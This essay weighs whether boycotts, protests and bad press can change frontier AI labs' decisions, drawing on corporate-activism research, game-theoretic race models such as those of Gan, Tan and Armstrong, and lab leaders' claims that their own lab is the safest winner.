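# Reputational pressure on AI labs that believe they must win the race

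## Why public pressure moves ordinary companies and may not move AI labs

Reputational pressure is an attempt to change what a company does by making people think worse of it. Campaigners organise boycotts and protests, journalists publish embarrassing documents, employees sign open letters or resign, and politicians criticise companies in public. Companies often respond by withdrawing advertisements, changing suppliers, or adopting policies they had resisted for years. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence now use the same methods on the companies that build it. Anyone who plans or funds such a campaign, or thinks of speaking up from inside a company, faces the question of whether the pressure will change the specific decision it targets.

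Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Many of their leaders expect to build transformative AI, which would be able to do most valuable work, including AI research, and so change the economy and the balance of power. They expect to gain enormously from building it first, and many also think the world will be safer if their own lab does. While a brewer that apologises for an advertisement can still sell beer the following month, a lab's leaders may believe that agreeing to stop training for six months would lose them the race.

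Reputational cost is what a company loses because people think worse of it. It may lose sales, or find it harder to hire, raise money, keep partners or get politicians to listen. Reputational leverage is the power to change a company's decision by threatening or imposing that cost. A company can suffer a heavy reputational cost while its critics have no leverage, either because they have asked for nothing in particular or because they have asked the company to give up something it values more than its reputation. Leverage therefore depends a good deal on the demand, the specific change that the critics want, such as a published report, a delay or a pause.

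### The give-in rule

In August 2023 a campaigner who had recently stopped working on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group that presses food companies to treat animals better, described how those companies seemed to make up their minds. After enough campaigns the decision had come to look like a fairly simple financial comparison. A company gives in when

expected cost of holding out ≥ expected cost of conceding.

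We can call this the give-in rule. The left-hand side is everything the company expects to lose by resisting, including lost sales, unhappy staff, nervous partners and a higher chance of regulation, converted into money as best the managers can. Only losses that conceding would avoid count, so sales to customers who have left for good are excluded. The right-hand side is the cost of the change itself, adjusted for other expected effects of conceding. Managers may fear that giving in will encourage activists to demand more, which raises the cost. They may also expect good publicity, which lowers it.

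The campaigner called the rule an oversimplification and said it was speculation based on experience, with no statistics behind it. People in companies act for many reasons besides profit, and sometimes they concede because they think the critics are right. Managers also have to guess at both costs. The campaigner still thought some such comparison explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and those that didn't.

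The campaigner worried that an AI lab could lose far more by giving in to a campaign than an ordinary company would. A large food company can switch to cage-free eggs within weeks or months, and pays perhaps a low-double-digit percentage more for a single ingredient. Managers can work out the most it will cost before they agree to anything, and campaigners can estimate how much pressure they need to apply. A lab that agrees to slow down can't calculate its maximum loss in the same way. If the delay lets a rival get first to a technology that will remake the economy, the lab may lose most of what it hoped to become. The campaigner doubted that this loss had any limit, and inferred that a campaign would need to threaten an absurd amount of financial damage before a lab adopted safeguards that really slowed it down. Oil may be an older example. The campaigner suggested that decades of bad publicity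 have done little to slow the fossil fuel industry because selling more oil is worth far more than the publicity costs.

"Unbounded" is too strong if taken literally, because a finite prize multiplied by a change in the odds of winning it gives a finite loss. In practice, it means that nobody can name the ceiling in advance and that leaders who believe in the prize will put it very high. The argument also applies only to demands that would slow a lab down. Publishing a safety report that already exists takes some lawyers' time and causes a little embarrassment, so a lab facing that demand is in much the same position as any other company. The campaigner also largely came to accept the reply that a close race makes setbacks more damaging to the lab, which raises the left-hand side as well.

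### What protests and boycotts do to ordinary companies

One person's experience with food companies is weak evidence for a general rule, but researchers have also studied activism against companies. Much of this research comes from Brayden King at Northwestern University.

In the clearest cases, public pressure reduces sales. During the 1960 sit-ins against segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, regular customers stayed away from the targeted stores. One Woolworth's manager estimated the cost to the store at about $200,000 and reported that the year's profits had fallen by half. Woolworth's and other stores eventually agreed to integrate, which is roughly what one would expect from the give-in rule.

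Few modern boycotts hurt a company's revenue that much, yet companies concede fairly often. King collected 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that were covered by five national newspapers. They targeted 177 firms, and about 25 percent produced a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Kellogg Insight describes a count of 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2009 that found a similar rate of about 22 percent.

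A typical boycott probably has a less than one-in-four chance of winning. The 133 boycotts behind those figures were prominent enough to make the national press, and less publicized ones presumably do worse. Many of the concessions also cost companies little. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over a television advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*). Toyota pulled the advertisement and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent. The spending increase cost real money, but Toyota chose the figure and knew what it was agreeing to.

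King argues that companies may concede to a boycott even if customers keep buying, because boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations through press coverage. King (2008), *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined a sample of boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media coverage, and the effect was stronger where the company's reputation had already declined. Investors seem to react too. According to the Kellogg School's account, the target's share price fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. The coverage may not have caused the concessions, though. Reporters don't pick boycotts at random, and a grievance serious enough to attract heavy coverage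 may be one that a company would have found hard to resist anyway.

Protests in general have a similar and rather small effect. Share-price data exist for 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. From twenty days before each protest to five days after it, the target's shares returned on average about 1 percentage point less than expected from their usual relation to the market. The average shortfall was 0.4 points for protests that did not coincide with other big company news, such as earnings announcements or lawsuits.

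The effects varied considerably around these averages, and some of the variation is discouraging for anyone targeting an AI lab. Protests about labour or consumer issues did more damage than others, by roughly 4 and 5.5 percentage points respectively. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a point. Adding a boycott to the protest made no detectable difference. Companies that the newspaper had covered heavily in the previous year suffered less, perhaps because investors had little left to learn about them. Frontier labs are among the most written-about companies in the world, and a complaint about catastrophic risk concerns neither wages nor a faulty product. If the old pattern still holds, investors would probably react little to such a complaint.

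Public pressure may still affect a lab that presents itself as the responsible one in its industry. Boycotts of companies high on *Fortune* magazine's "Most Admired" list drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies, and King advised admired companies to concede early. The data end in 2005, so they can't confirm that the same holds for AI labs.

The simple give-in rule leaves out a third option, which is to publicize good works while keeping the disputed practice. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) followed 221 boycotts and found that the targets put out significantly more of this publicity once a boycott began, especially when the boycott got more press. Such publicity makes it easier to hold out. Burger King did something similar in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted the chain for sponsoring television shows that the group considered indecent. After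 two months, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television. Waiting costs even less, and King has more recently suggested, in remarks published by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that companies might now do better to wait a boycott out, because there are so many boycotts that no single controversy holds attention for long.

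### When customers really do leave

The best-measured recent case is the boycott of Bud Light, which began in April 2023 when conservative customers stopped buying the beer after the brand worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales were down 28 percent over the next three months, with a bigger drop in predominantly Republican counties than in Democratic ones. A consumer boycott can therefore cut a brand's sales by more than a quarter, at least when stores sell a near-identical product beside it.

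Boycotts and bad press usually don't do lasting damage to a company's sales. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022) studied the 2020 boycott of the food company Goya. They found that calls to boycott far outnumbered calls to support the company, on social media and in the press, but sales rose by 22 percent because sympathisers bought more. That gain vanished within three weeks. Bad press over a retailer's social conduct also mostly has very little effect, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. The loss is often less than one store visit a day, and in almost every case visits returned to normal within six weeks. The retailer Target is an exception. A boycott over its retreat from diversity programmes coincided with a major downturn in visits and sales (Fortune, 2026), though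 that alone doesn't establish how much of the downturn the boycott caused.

Surveys make consumer power look much greater. In an October 2026 poll of 1,115 American shoppers, 51 percent said they had stopped buying from a company over its politics in the past year, up from 30 percent in a 2024 poll by the same pollster. But Newsweek's *Why more Americans are taking politics to the checkout* (2026) also reports consumer-behaviour experts' warning that what people tell pollsters they will do can differ from what they buy. Sales figures would therefore be more useful to a campaigner.

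Even a huge loss of sales does not necessarily give buyers leverage. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties as Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and the frontier lab xAI, became a partisan figure. It estimates that without that effect Tesla would have sold between 1 and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025. Industry analysts doubted the estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best full year in the country came to only about 671,000 cars, although Gillingham replied that the company could have managed the higher output. Even half the estimated loss would be very large, but it would tell us little about what those buyers could have won, because the study measures a reaction to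 Musk's politics in general rather than an offer to come back in return for a particular change.

Protest has helped stop at least one very expensive project. The Long Island Lighting Company planned a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, and public opinion at first favoured it. Protests began after the plant had won an initial approval. Once the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had shown people what could go wrong, the protesters shifted the argument from energy supply to safety and emergency plans. Residents concluded that the company didn't take safety seriously, investors lost confidence, and costs climbed until the company abandoned the project. Abandoning a power plant is a far bigger concession than withdrawing an advertisement, but I am wary of attributing it to reputation alone.

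The protesters could target a licensing process, and the rising cost of continuing with the plant ended it. Broad campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s likewise worked better when the firms were highly visible, and when government action or heavy press scrutiny supported the campaigns.

None of these companies believed that a few months' delay could make it lose a decisive place in the future economy, so their record isn't conclusive evidence of how a frontier lab would behave. It does show the scale of the losses, with share-price falls of around 1 percent being typical and a 28 percent drop in sales exceptional.

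Judging a particular campaign against a lab requires rough numbers for both sides of the give-in rule. The first inputs are the prize, which is what the leaders think the winner gains over the losers, and how much of it depends on being first. Another is the belief gap, which is how much likelier the leaders think a safe outcome is if their own lab wins than if a rival does. Together with the delay the demand would cause, these give the threshold pressure, the smallest avoidable loss that would make conceding the better choice. One can then compare the threshold with the pressure labs have faced, including the boycott of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and look for the kinds of pressure and the demands that make it possible to reach that threshold.

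## Estimating the prize and how much of it depends on arriving first

In early 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI, according to Fast Company Middle East. Its pitch deck for investors, which the technology site TechCrunch obtained, described AI models that could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Anthropic believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Taken literally, this forecast implies that a long delay in either year would be close to fatal for a lab.

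Other leaders have said that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that Meta might end up misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought the risk of spending too little was higher. Two months later, Sam Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious danger for OpenAI than having too much.

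These remarks give a rough idea of how much leaders think they would lose by being late. A chief executive who would rather waste $200 billion than fall behind probably won't give up a lead to save a few billion dollars in sales. But all three were defending enormous budgets, and some of the spending would be useful even if the race turned out not to matter. Pichai pointed out that Google could put spare data centres to other uses. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the spending announcements "kind of frothy" and said that some companies were trying to buy so many data centres that they would over-leverage themselves. But a leader can believe the prize is very large and still think that a rival is overpaying for a chance to win it.

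### From a market to a prize

News reports in August 2026 put Anthropic's potential market at more than $30 trillion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an older estimate by other researchers that puts the global value of AI at up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. These figures don't measure how much a lab would gain by arriving first, so they don't show that the prize would outweigh any amount of bad publicity.

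The prize is much smaller than the market. Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, write it as A − B, where A is the payoff to whoever arrives first and B is the payoff to whoever comes second. Most of a market's value goes to customers, chipmakers, cloud companies and firms that build products on top of the models, rather than to the labs. Some of the labs' revenue also goes to the losers.

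Suppose, for illustration, that the labs together collect a tenth of a $30 trillion market, that the winner takes half of that and a typical loser a sixth, and that 30 percent of revenue is profit. The winner then earns $1 trillion more in revenue than the loser, and $300 billion more in profit. The difference in profit is a hundredth of the $30 trillion headline figure, which is still enormous but easier to compare with other sums.

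A valuation isn't the prize either, because it averages over outcomes where the lab wins and where it doesn't. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, in a funding round that took it past OpenAI, according to Fortune. That figure includes whatever Anthropic would be worth if it lost, so the prize could be smaller than the valuation, or larger if investors think winning is unlikely but extremely lucrative. Valuations also change too fast to rely on heavily. Less than six months earlier, Fortune's *How Anthropic grew* (2025) had put the figure at $183 billion.

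Money is also only part of what leaders hope to win. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, geopolitical leverage and military advantage among the possible gains from being first. Nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on these, and a leader who mainly wants a say in how the technology turns out may not try. Such a leader might tolerate a fall in sales that would alarm an ordinary chief executive, unless the fall also threatened the lab's ability to stay near the front.

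### How much a head start is worth

A large prize makes delay harmful to a lab only if the delay changes who wins it. In a winner-take-all contest, nearly the whole prize goes to whoever arrives first, so even a short delay can be ruinous when the race is close. If labs that arrive later can still win customers and influence, a lab can tolerate some delay.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a very simple winner-take-all race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the project succeeds. If it fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

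Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It measures the prize for winning as a fraction of the difference in value between a team's own success and a disaster. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win and a little more likely to cause a disaster when it does. The teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, which happens at

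s = μ / (e × n)

where s is the safety level, n is the number of teams, and μ is the range over which capability varies. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.) With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams cared half as much about beating each other, they would take full precautions and the risk would vanish.

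When the teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team can therefore be more careful when its nearest rival is far behind. This means a campaigner's demand could be easy for one lab to meet and very hard for another, or could become hard for the same lab within a few months. However, the teams in this model have no customers, staff or reputations, and they can only speed up by being less safe.

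Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the assumption that the first to arrive always wins. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the contest as a lottery in which earlier arrival buys better odds. If lab n arrives in month Tₙ, its probability of winning the commercial prize is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

where the sum runs over all the labs. (Here e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.) The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how strongly a month's lead changes the odds. At κ = 0 arrival dates don't matter at all, and at very high values the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Only the gaps between labs count, so if every lab arrived a month later, nobody's chances would change.

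Gan's main example uses κ = 0.075 a month. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three were level. Most people who call the race winner-take-all presumably mean something much more extreme.

The formula also shows how much a lab would lose from a delay. In the table, three labs start level, each with a 33.3 percent chance of winning, and one is then delayed. Gan also tries half and double the main value of κ. The last row is an arbitrary example of a race that is close to winner-take-all.

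| κ per month | A year's lead multiplies the odds by | Chance of winning after a 1-month delay | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.6 | 32.5% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| 0.075 | 2.5 | 31.7% | 24.2% | 16.9% |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | 30.1% | 16.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | about 400 | 23.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

At Gan's value of κ, the lab loses about 9 percentage points from a six-month delay. In the near-winner-take-all case it loses 31 points, almost everything it had. The losses in the one-month column vary much less, so people who disagree about κ can still agree that a short delay is acceptable.

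Cutting research also delays a lab less than one might expect, because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months. A lab that slows down therefore has more computing power when it reaches the later and harder stages. In the main example, halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays a lab's arrival from month 18 to about month 22. If its two rivals carried on as before, its chance of winning would fall from 33 to about 27 percent.

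### Where the number comes from

Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumed that three racing labs each put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for this to be each lab's best choice.

The calculation begins with the risk that a delay would avoid. In the main example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the assumed pace, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others would explain why labs pass up a reduction of 0.0075, but not one this large. Gan attributes the remaining 0.075 or so to the contest. With three labs and a prize worth half the industry's final value, κ is 0.075.

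The answer therefore changes with the assumptions, sometimes by a lot. The assumed pace determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value. If the prize were a quarter of the total, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's lead would multiply the odds by 6. If the prize were three quarters, κ would have to be 0.05, and a year's lead would multiply the odds by about 1.8.

The assumed danger matters even more. Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, where a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.017, which leaves much less for the contest to explain. Working backwards from Gan's formula, κ falls to about 0.01, and a year's lead improves the odds by little more than a tenth, even though nothing about customers or competitors has changed. No value of κ fits if the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent or, in the main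 example, if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months.

So 0.075 is a convenient value for worked examples, and Gan describes the whole calibration as illustrative. That value is not evidence that a year's lead is worth odds of 2.5 to 1. Anyone using the formula should try several values and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

The model is more helpful for distinguishing a lab's valuation from the prize. Gan gives every surviving lab a basic value and adds a prize three times as large for the winner, so a winner is worth four times as much as a loser. Suppose investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion on this basis and gave it a one-in-three chance of winning. It would be worth about $480 billion if it lost and $1.9 trillion if it won, so the prize would be a little over $1.4 trillion. The fourfold ratio is an assumption, like the rest of the model, but the example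 shows how a prize can exceed the value of a company competing for it.

### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that leaders may not slow down even if they think the race could end in disaster for everyone, themselves included, and however bad that disaster would be.

Tan considers two sides that are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, which here amounts to transformative AI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let q be the chance that deployment goes safely, V the value of the technology, S the follower's share of that value, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and I the cost of deploying. (Tan writes π for q.) The payoffs are

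leading = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

following = SqV − (1 − q)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a one-half chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, and, if safe, is worth 6 to the leader and nothing to the follower. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10 for each side, leading is worth −3 and following −5, so each side tries to deploy first. If the loss would be 100, leading is worth −48 and following −50, so leading is still better by 2. Tan calls the range of cases in which a side deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

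The algebra is right, but Tan's equations assume that if one side holds back, the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk. Yet Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time. If the rival would have needed another few months, those months should make its deployment safer.

Suppose the rival's later deployment would have a 60 percent chance of going safely instead of 50. Following now costs 0.4 × D, while leading still carries a 50 percent risk. With D at 10, leading remains slightly better. With D at 100, following is worth −40 and leading −48, so the sensible choice is to wait. The balance tips when a catastrophe costs more than 20, a little over three times the value of the technology. A ten-point difference in risk is enough to bring the catastrophe back into the decision. (If the leaders think their rival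 is less safe than they are, the difference pushes them the other way, and adds what Tan calls a saviour premium to the value of winning.)

Tan's result also holds only if the follower gets very little of the value. If the follower kept 40 percent of the value in the same example, following would beat leading even against a rival that deployed immediately.

Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. Their players are two countries, which each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries pay a cost c, for the added risk of catastrophe, if either of them accelerates. A country facing a restrained rival therefore gains

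(0.5 − x)(A − B)

by accelerating, and pays c. Say that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that the slower country would still win 30 percent of the time. Accelerating then gains 0.2 × 80, or 16.

If c is below 16, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think about AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a typical version of the argument, which ends "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If c is above 16, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country wants to be the one that brings on the risk. Mutual acceleration is stable too, so the countries still need a way to trust each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that catastrophic risks that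 accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice countries make before the race begins, whereas the race is already under way. In both models, however, the shared risk gives a side no reason to hold back if its rival will race regardless. The decision depends on whether the leaders think holding back would make the world safer, either because the rival would slow down too or because it isn't ready. Both models are about states, with the United States and China in mind. Labs in the same country may be in a less desperate position because they share a government that could bind them all.

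Tan adds a penalty that falls only on the side that deploys an unsafe system. Unlike the harm from a catastrophe, this penalty doesn't cancel when a lab compares leading with following, so it makes deployment less attractive. In the example above, leading beats following by 2, so an expected private penalty of more than 2 would reverse the choice, whether the harm from a catastrophe is 10 or 100. Reputational damage is private in this sense. A lab that loses staff or customers over a reckless release loses them alone, and its rivals may even gain them. The prospect of a much smaller loss that only their own lab would bear may therefore deter leaders more than warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be.

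How soon leaders expect transformative AI also matters. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with each country earning ordinary returns until the technology arrives. Those returns matter more when the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round. By the same logic, next year's sales should matter more to lab leaders who expect to wait a decade than to those who expect to finish in two years. Abraham and colleagues also note that hurried development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. A leader who took this risk seriously would see less to gain from racing.

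### People playing a race for money

These models describe what calculating players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a small race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and told each one to act as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points.

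Only a winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. Players who finished behind kept their points from the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

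The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In one analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It wasn't significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). A simpler analysis without the interactions between moves and position gave an estimate slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because people got ahead by playing unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later had AI models play the same game and found that reactions to race position differed from model to model.

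I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from any of this. The players were strangers in a short game for small stakes. The risk also fell only on the winner, so the experiment can't test Tan's argument about shared catastrophe. The results do fit the idea that people in a race watch their rivals more closely than they watch the danger. A lab's leaders might do the same. If so, pressure on one lab would work better when its rivals were visibly slowing down too.

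### Whether leads last

So far, there is little market evidence that an early lead is decisive. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI was worth around $27 billion and Anthropic $4.6 billion, according to Fast Company Middle East. About three years later, Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's. Ramp, which tracks spending at more than 50,000 American businesses, found in April 2026 that 34.4 percent of them were using Anthropic and 32.3 percent OpenAI. Two years earlier, Anthropic's share had been 0.03 percent.

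Customers can switch models fairly easily because the leading ones do similar things and businesses can often rent them through a supplier they already use. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, which belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google also earns something when a customer prefers Claude to Google's own models, because it has agreed to supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity. Arrangements like this narrow the gap between winning and losing, at least for companies that sell to their competitors.

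When customers can switch easily, a lab can recover from a delay, but it can also lose customers quickly during one. A chief executive who has just watched a much larger rival get overtaken may still worry about falling behind.

The 2023 pitch deck could also turn out to be partly right. Anthropic's prediction that the leaders would pull away from everyone else is compatible with a few labs trading places at the top while nobody new can afford to join them. In that market, much of the prize would go to the labs that stay in the leading group, and which of them was ahead in a given month would matter less. A lab would then lose little from a short delay but a great deal from one long enough to drop it out of the group. Gan's formula has no such threshold, since every extra month changes the odds by the same proportion.

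A more serious objection is that the market to date may be a poor guide to what comes next. If AI systems take over AI research, the lab with the best system improves fastest, and a small lead can grow into a very large one. In Gan's model, getting from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, because research becomes ten times as productive along the way. A lab three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. A three-month lead that hardly mattered to a business choosing a chatbot in 2024 could matter enormously under these conditions.

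To turn a gap in capability into a prize, the leader would still have to keep its methods from leaking, since rivals could catch up by copying them. It would also have to continue at full speed through the most dangerous stretch. Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the progress, so those last three months are when a lab would have most reason to pause. And the government would have to let one company keep such an advantage. All of this is possible, but each step gives rivals some chance to catch up or claim a share.

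I think the evidence favours a fairly low κ for ordinary commercial competition but leaves it very uncertain for the period when AI does most AI research. The give-in rule depends more on what leaders believe about that period than on what is true of it. If a lab's leaders expect automated research within a year, we should expect them to treat losing even a few months as serious, whatever happened to OpenAI's lead. If they expect it much later, the same delay should look to them more like an ordinary business setback.

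## Weighing leaders' belief that their own lab is the safest winner

Leaders of AI labs want to win the race partly for money and influence, but many also think the world would be in more danger if a rival won. Founders of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all given some version of this belief as a reason for building the technology themselves. A leader who holds it will see a concession that sets the lab back as a risk to everyone, as well as to the company.

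### What the founders have said

OpenAI's version of this belief is the oldest. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hand the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints them.

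The worry about Google seems to have been about who would control the technology. Altman did not claim in his email to be better at safety. In 2016 Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's lab DeepMind won, according to Tom's Hardware. By September 2017, less than two years after OpenAI's launch, two of its other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had the same worry about Musk. They agreed that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), but told Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator too.

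Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in July 2023. NBC San Diego reported him saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way". In remarks published by CMSWire, he said he couldn't do much to influence the outcome as a spectator, but could take part and build an alternative that was "hopefully better than" Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft. He thought it would be better because the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as he said in a talk covered by Fortune (2023).

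Anthropic's founders began by arguing that safety research required working with the most capable models. Their *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that many of the worst problems might only appear in AI systems close to human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI models should think and behave, is blunter and calls building a dangerous technology a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

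People often take this to mean that Anthropic trusts nobody else. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic replied that it had never claimed to be the only company that could build safe and powerful AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Amodei later called the charge an "outrageous lie" in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered.

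Amodei's denial is compatible with a belief gap, because a leader can think that rivals have a decent chance of getting it right and still think their own lab has a better one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a fuller account of why Anthropic exists. Its aim is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". On this account, a lead is valuable because it makes rivals safer. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

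A leader who thinks this way should mind losing first place somewhat less than one who wants to keep rivals from finishing the race, because rivals may keep the practices they have already copied after the lab loses its lead. But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he does want to beat those states.

### The saviour premium

In Tan's basic model, both sides have the same chance of deploying safely, so the loss from a catastrophe cancels out. Tan quantifies the belief gap by using separate chances, π_self for the leader's own system and π_rival for the rival's. As before, V is the value of the technology if it is safe, D is the loss from a catastrophe as the leader reckons it, and I is the cost of deploying.

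Suppose that whoever comes second gets none of the value. Then

leading = π_self·V − (1 − π_self)·D − I

following = −(1 − π_rival)·D

The follower deploys nothing and earns nothing, but still suffers if the rival's system fails. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

leading − following = π_self·V − I − (1 − π_self)·D + (1 − π_rival)·D

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one −D and one +D, which cancel, so

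leading − following = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The first two terms are the ordinary business case for winning. The last term, the saviour premium, is the belief gap times the loss from a catastrophe.

Even a small belief gap can be worth more than the business. If a leader puts D at $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, each percentage point of the gap adds $1 trillion to the value of winning. That is more than investors thought Anthropic was worth in May 2026.

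| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Premium at a gap of 0.1 points | At 1 point | At 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $50 trillion |

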